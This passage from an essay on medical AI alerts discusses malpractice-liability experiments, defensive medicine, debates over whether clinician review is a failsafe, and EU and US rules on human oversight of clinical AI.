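In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about treatment. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. The study repeated an American experiment from March 2020, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, and added German participants. German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts, so doctors' opinions matter more there than in an American jury trial.

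Participants rated how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings. (The German doctors' 6.07 appears in the published text as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

| The doctor's decision | American public | German doctors | German public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
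| Rejected the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Accepted a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected a nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

All three groups thought worse of a doctor who rejected standard advice from an AI than of one who accepted it. But the doctor who rejected it had also given an unusual dose, so the comparison mixes the effect of rejecting the AI's advice with the effect of departing from normal care.

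Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of going against the AI. Among Americans, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 with the AI's support and 5.03 against its advice. For the nonstandard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. Going against the AI lowered the doctor's score by about 0.4 points with either dose. Among German doctors, the penalty was clear only for the nonstandard dose, and among the German public, only for the standard one.

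The penalty is modest, since even doctors who rejected the AI scored above the midpoint in every group. Under rules set in advance, the researchers excluded over two-fifths of the 4,961 participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks, so the ratings come from the more attentive participants.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law needn't discourage doctors from using AI, which is reassuring if the worry is that they will be afraid to follow good advice. With alerts, the danger may instead be that doctors are afraid to dismiss the ones that are wrong.

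### How liability could change a doctor's threshold

Pauker and Kassirer's formula shows how fear of a lawsuit could affect decisions. Suppose a doctor normally follows up an alert when the chance of disease is above 3%. If fear of being sued makes a missed case feel twice as bad, the threshold falls to about 1.5%. The doctor will now follow up alerts for patients with a 2% chance of disease, acting on 49 false alerts for every true one.

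Most of those 49 never reach a jury, because when a doctor rightly dismisses a false alert, nobody is harmed and so nobody sues. The dismissals that reach court are mainly the ones that went wrong, so a doctor who fears being sued has a reason to accept almost every flag. Bernstein calls the likely result "defensive medicine", with more scans, higher costs and more anxious patients. In the experiment with boxes on chest X-rays, radiologists accepted slightly more false flags when the AI result stayed on file, which hints at this.

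Accepting a flag isn't always safe for the doctor either. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, quotes a warning from Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, that they risk a negligence claim if they reject good AI advice and may become a "liability sink" if they follow bad advice. Which of these a doctor fears more probably depends on what accepting the flag would lead to, because a follow-up scan carries little legal risk and an unnecessary operation carries a good deal.

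These experiments set no legal precedent. Participants read a short description with fewer details than a real jury would get. An American jury also hears opposing experts, who could argue about whether the abnormality was visible and whether earlier treatment would have helped.

There are few actual court decisions. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama wrongful-death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The case suggests how a contract can move responsibility from a developer towards a doctor, but it doesn't settle when a doctor may overrule an alert.

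NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 calling for laws to protect doctors who decline to follow an AI recommendation. Such laws would make it easier to reject a false alert, but if they covered every rejection, they would also protect a doctor who dismissed a correct alert without looking at it.

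Another AMA proposal, that AI companies disclose their products' performance and limits, seems more useful here. Courts could then hear how often an alert is wrong, and doctors could learn this before deciding whether to follow one.

### The argument that a clinician in the loop is not a failsafe

"Clinician in the loop" means that a clinician reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it. Toro-Tobon et al. (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, published in *The BMJ*, that this arrangement shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe.

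The article opens with an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. A doctor who overrides it must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient's care has been delayed and the doctor may be liable.

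The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs.
2. This protects patients only if clinicians can reliably detect and correct the AI's errors while also caring for patients.
3. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they often can't see how the software reached its answer.
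4. They will therefore miss some errors, yet the arrangement makes them the final guarantors of the system's safety.

The claim about time has good support, since emergency doctors opened the SHAKED system less often as their shifts went on. The reader experiments and the first Nairobi study also give plenty of evidence that clinicians don't reliably catch errors. *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* viewpoint (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), goes further and calls this kind of oversight symbolic.

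Calling clinician review "symbolic" is too strong for some of the settings in this literature. The consensus readers in Stockholm and the clinicians who answered TREWS alerts made mistakes, but a hospital that acted on every flag would have treated or tested many more healthy people. The evidence supports the narrower claim that it isn't a failsafe.

The thyroid example also assumes that overriding the AI takes more effort than accepting it. That depends on how a hospital designs its forms, and with TREWS, accepting took more effort than overriding.

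The endocrinologist also has options between a biopsy and doing nothing. A colleague could read the ultrasound without knowing the endocrinologist's or the AI's opinion, or the patient could return for another scan. Both options take time, but they suit cases where the doctor and the AI strongly disagree and the next step is invasive.

### The case for leaving the final decision with a clinician

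One argument against giving clinicians the final say is that they sometimes make the AI's answer worse. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. It adds that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. A written case also contains the facts someone thought worth recording, whereas Hart had to find the catheter himself.

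*The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026) describes an article by two physicians, Parsons of the University of Virginia and Rodman of Harvard. They accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions. They think somebody has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and take responsibility for the outcome, and that AI can't do this however accurate it becomes.

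This is a better argument for letting clinicians decide what to do about a disease than for letting them decide how likely it is. A doctor who talks to the patient is well placed to judge factors that change the threshold for acting, such as frailty and the patient's wishes, but may still struggle to tell whether an ECG pattern means heart disease. A clinician could therefore accept the software's probability and still decide against the scan.

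Parsons and Rodman's position is also compatible with much of what Toro-Tobon and colleagues write, because a clinician can have the final say without being the only protection against bad software. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) describes three levels of checking: central review by a body such as the FDA, local review by the hospital, and review by the individual clinician with the patient. If the first two work well, fewer false alerts reach the clinician, who can then more easily take the remaining alerts seriously.

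Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that sets four conditions for effective oversight. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. The Brisbane radiologists lacked much of the knowledge and said they also lacked the time. Hart had the knowledge and the time to examine his patient, but the charge nurse disputed his authority.

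The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that Price, a legal scholar, wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles now, with training and continuing support. In the longer term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI as a tool that can work without constant supervision. He has in mind places with few medical staff, where careful review of every output may be unrealistic. An evaluation of alerts would need to include what happens after a flag, since an accurate flag does little good if no one is available to do the scan.

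### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* explains that developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and that hospitals must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority under Article 26(2). The Act doesn't regulate clinicians directly, but in practice the person assigned is often a clinician.

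These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. These products would normally include medical devices.

Article 14 requires that the person overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. The article names automation bias but not the opposite error of dismissing correct alerts, although someone who properly understands a system's abilities should be less likely to make that error.

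*The EU AI Act*, a guide to help healthcare facilities follow the Act, goes further than the Act itself. It recommends structured procedures for overriding AI and says training should prevent staff from "reflexively dismissing" it as well as from accepting it blindly. It also warns that clinicians may favour the AI when it agrees with them and dismiss it when it doesn't. By contrast, the four psychological problems AHRQ lists in people who review AI all involve checking its output too little or failing to think beyond it.

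American rules on decision-support software also focus on over-reliance. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as ECGs, so most of the image-reading tools and ECG models in this field are still regulated as devices.

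Seeing the basis for a recommendation could help prevent both kinds of error, for instance by keeping a doctor from counting a normal temperature twice. But the American condition concerns what the software shows, and a clinician can see the basis for a correct alert and still reject it.

The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, Bettelheim reports. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Any monitoring would need to cover dismissed alerts as well as accepted ones, because a manufacturer that counts only the alerts that led to a diagnosis will miss the patients whose correct alerts clinicians dismissed.
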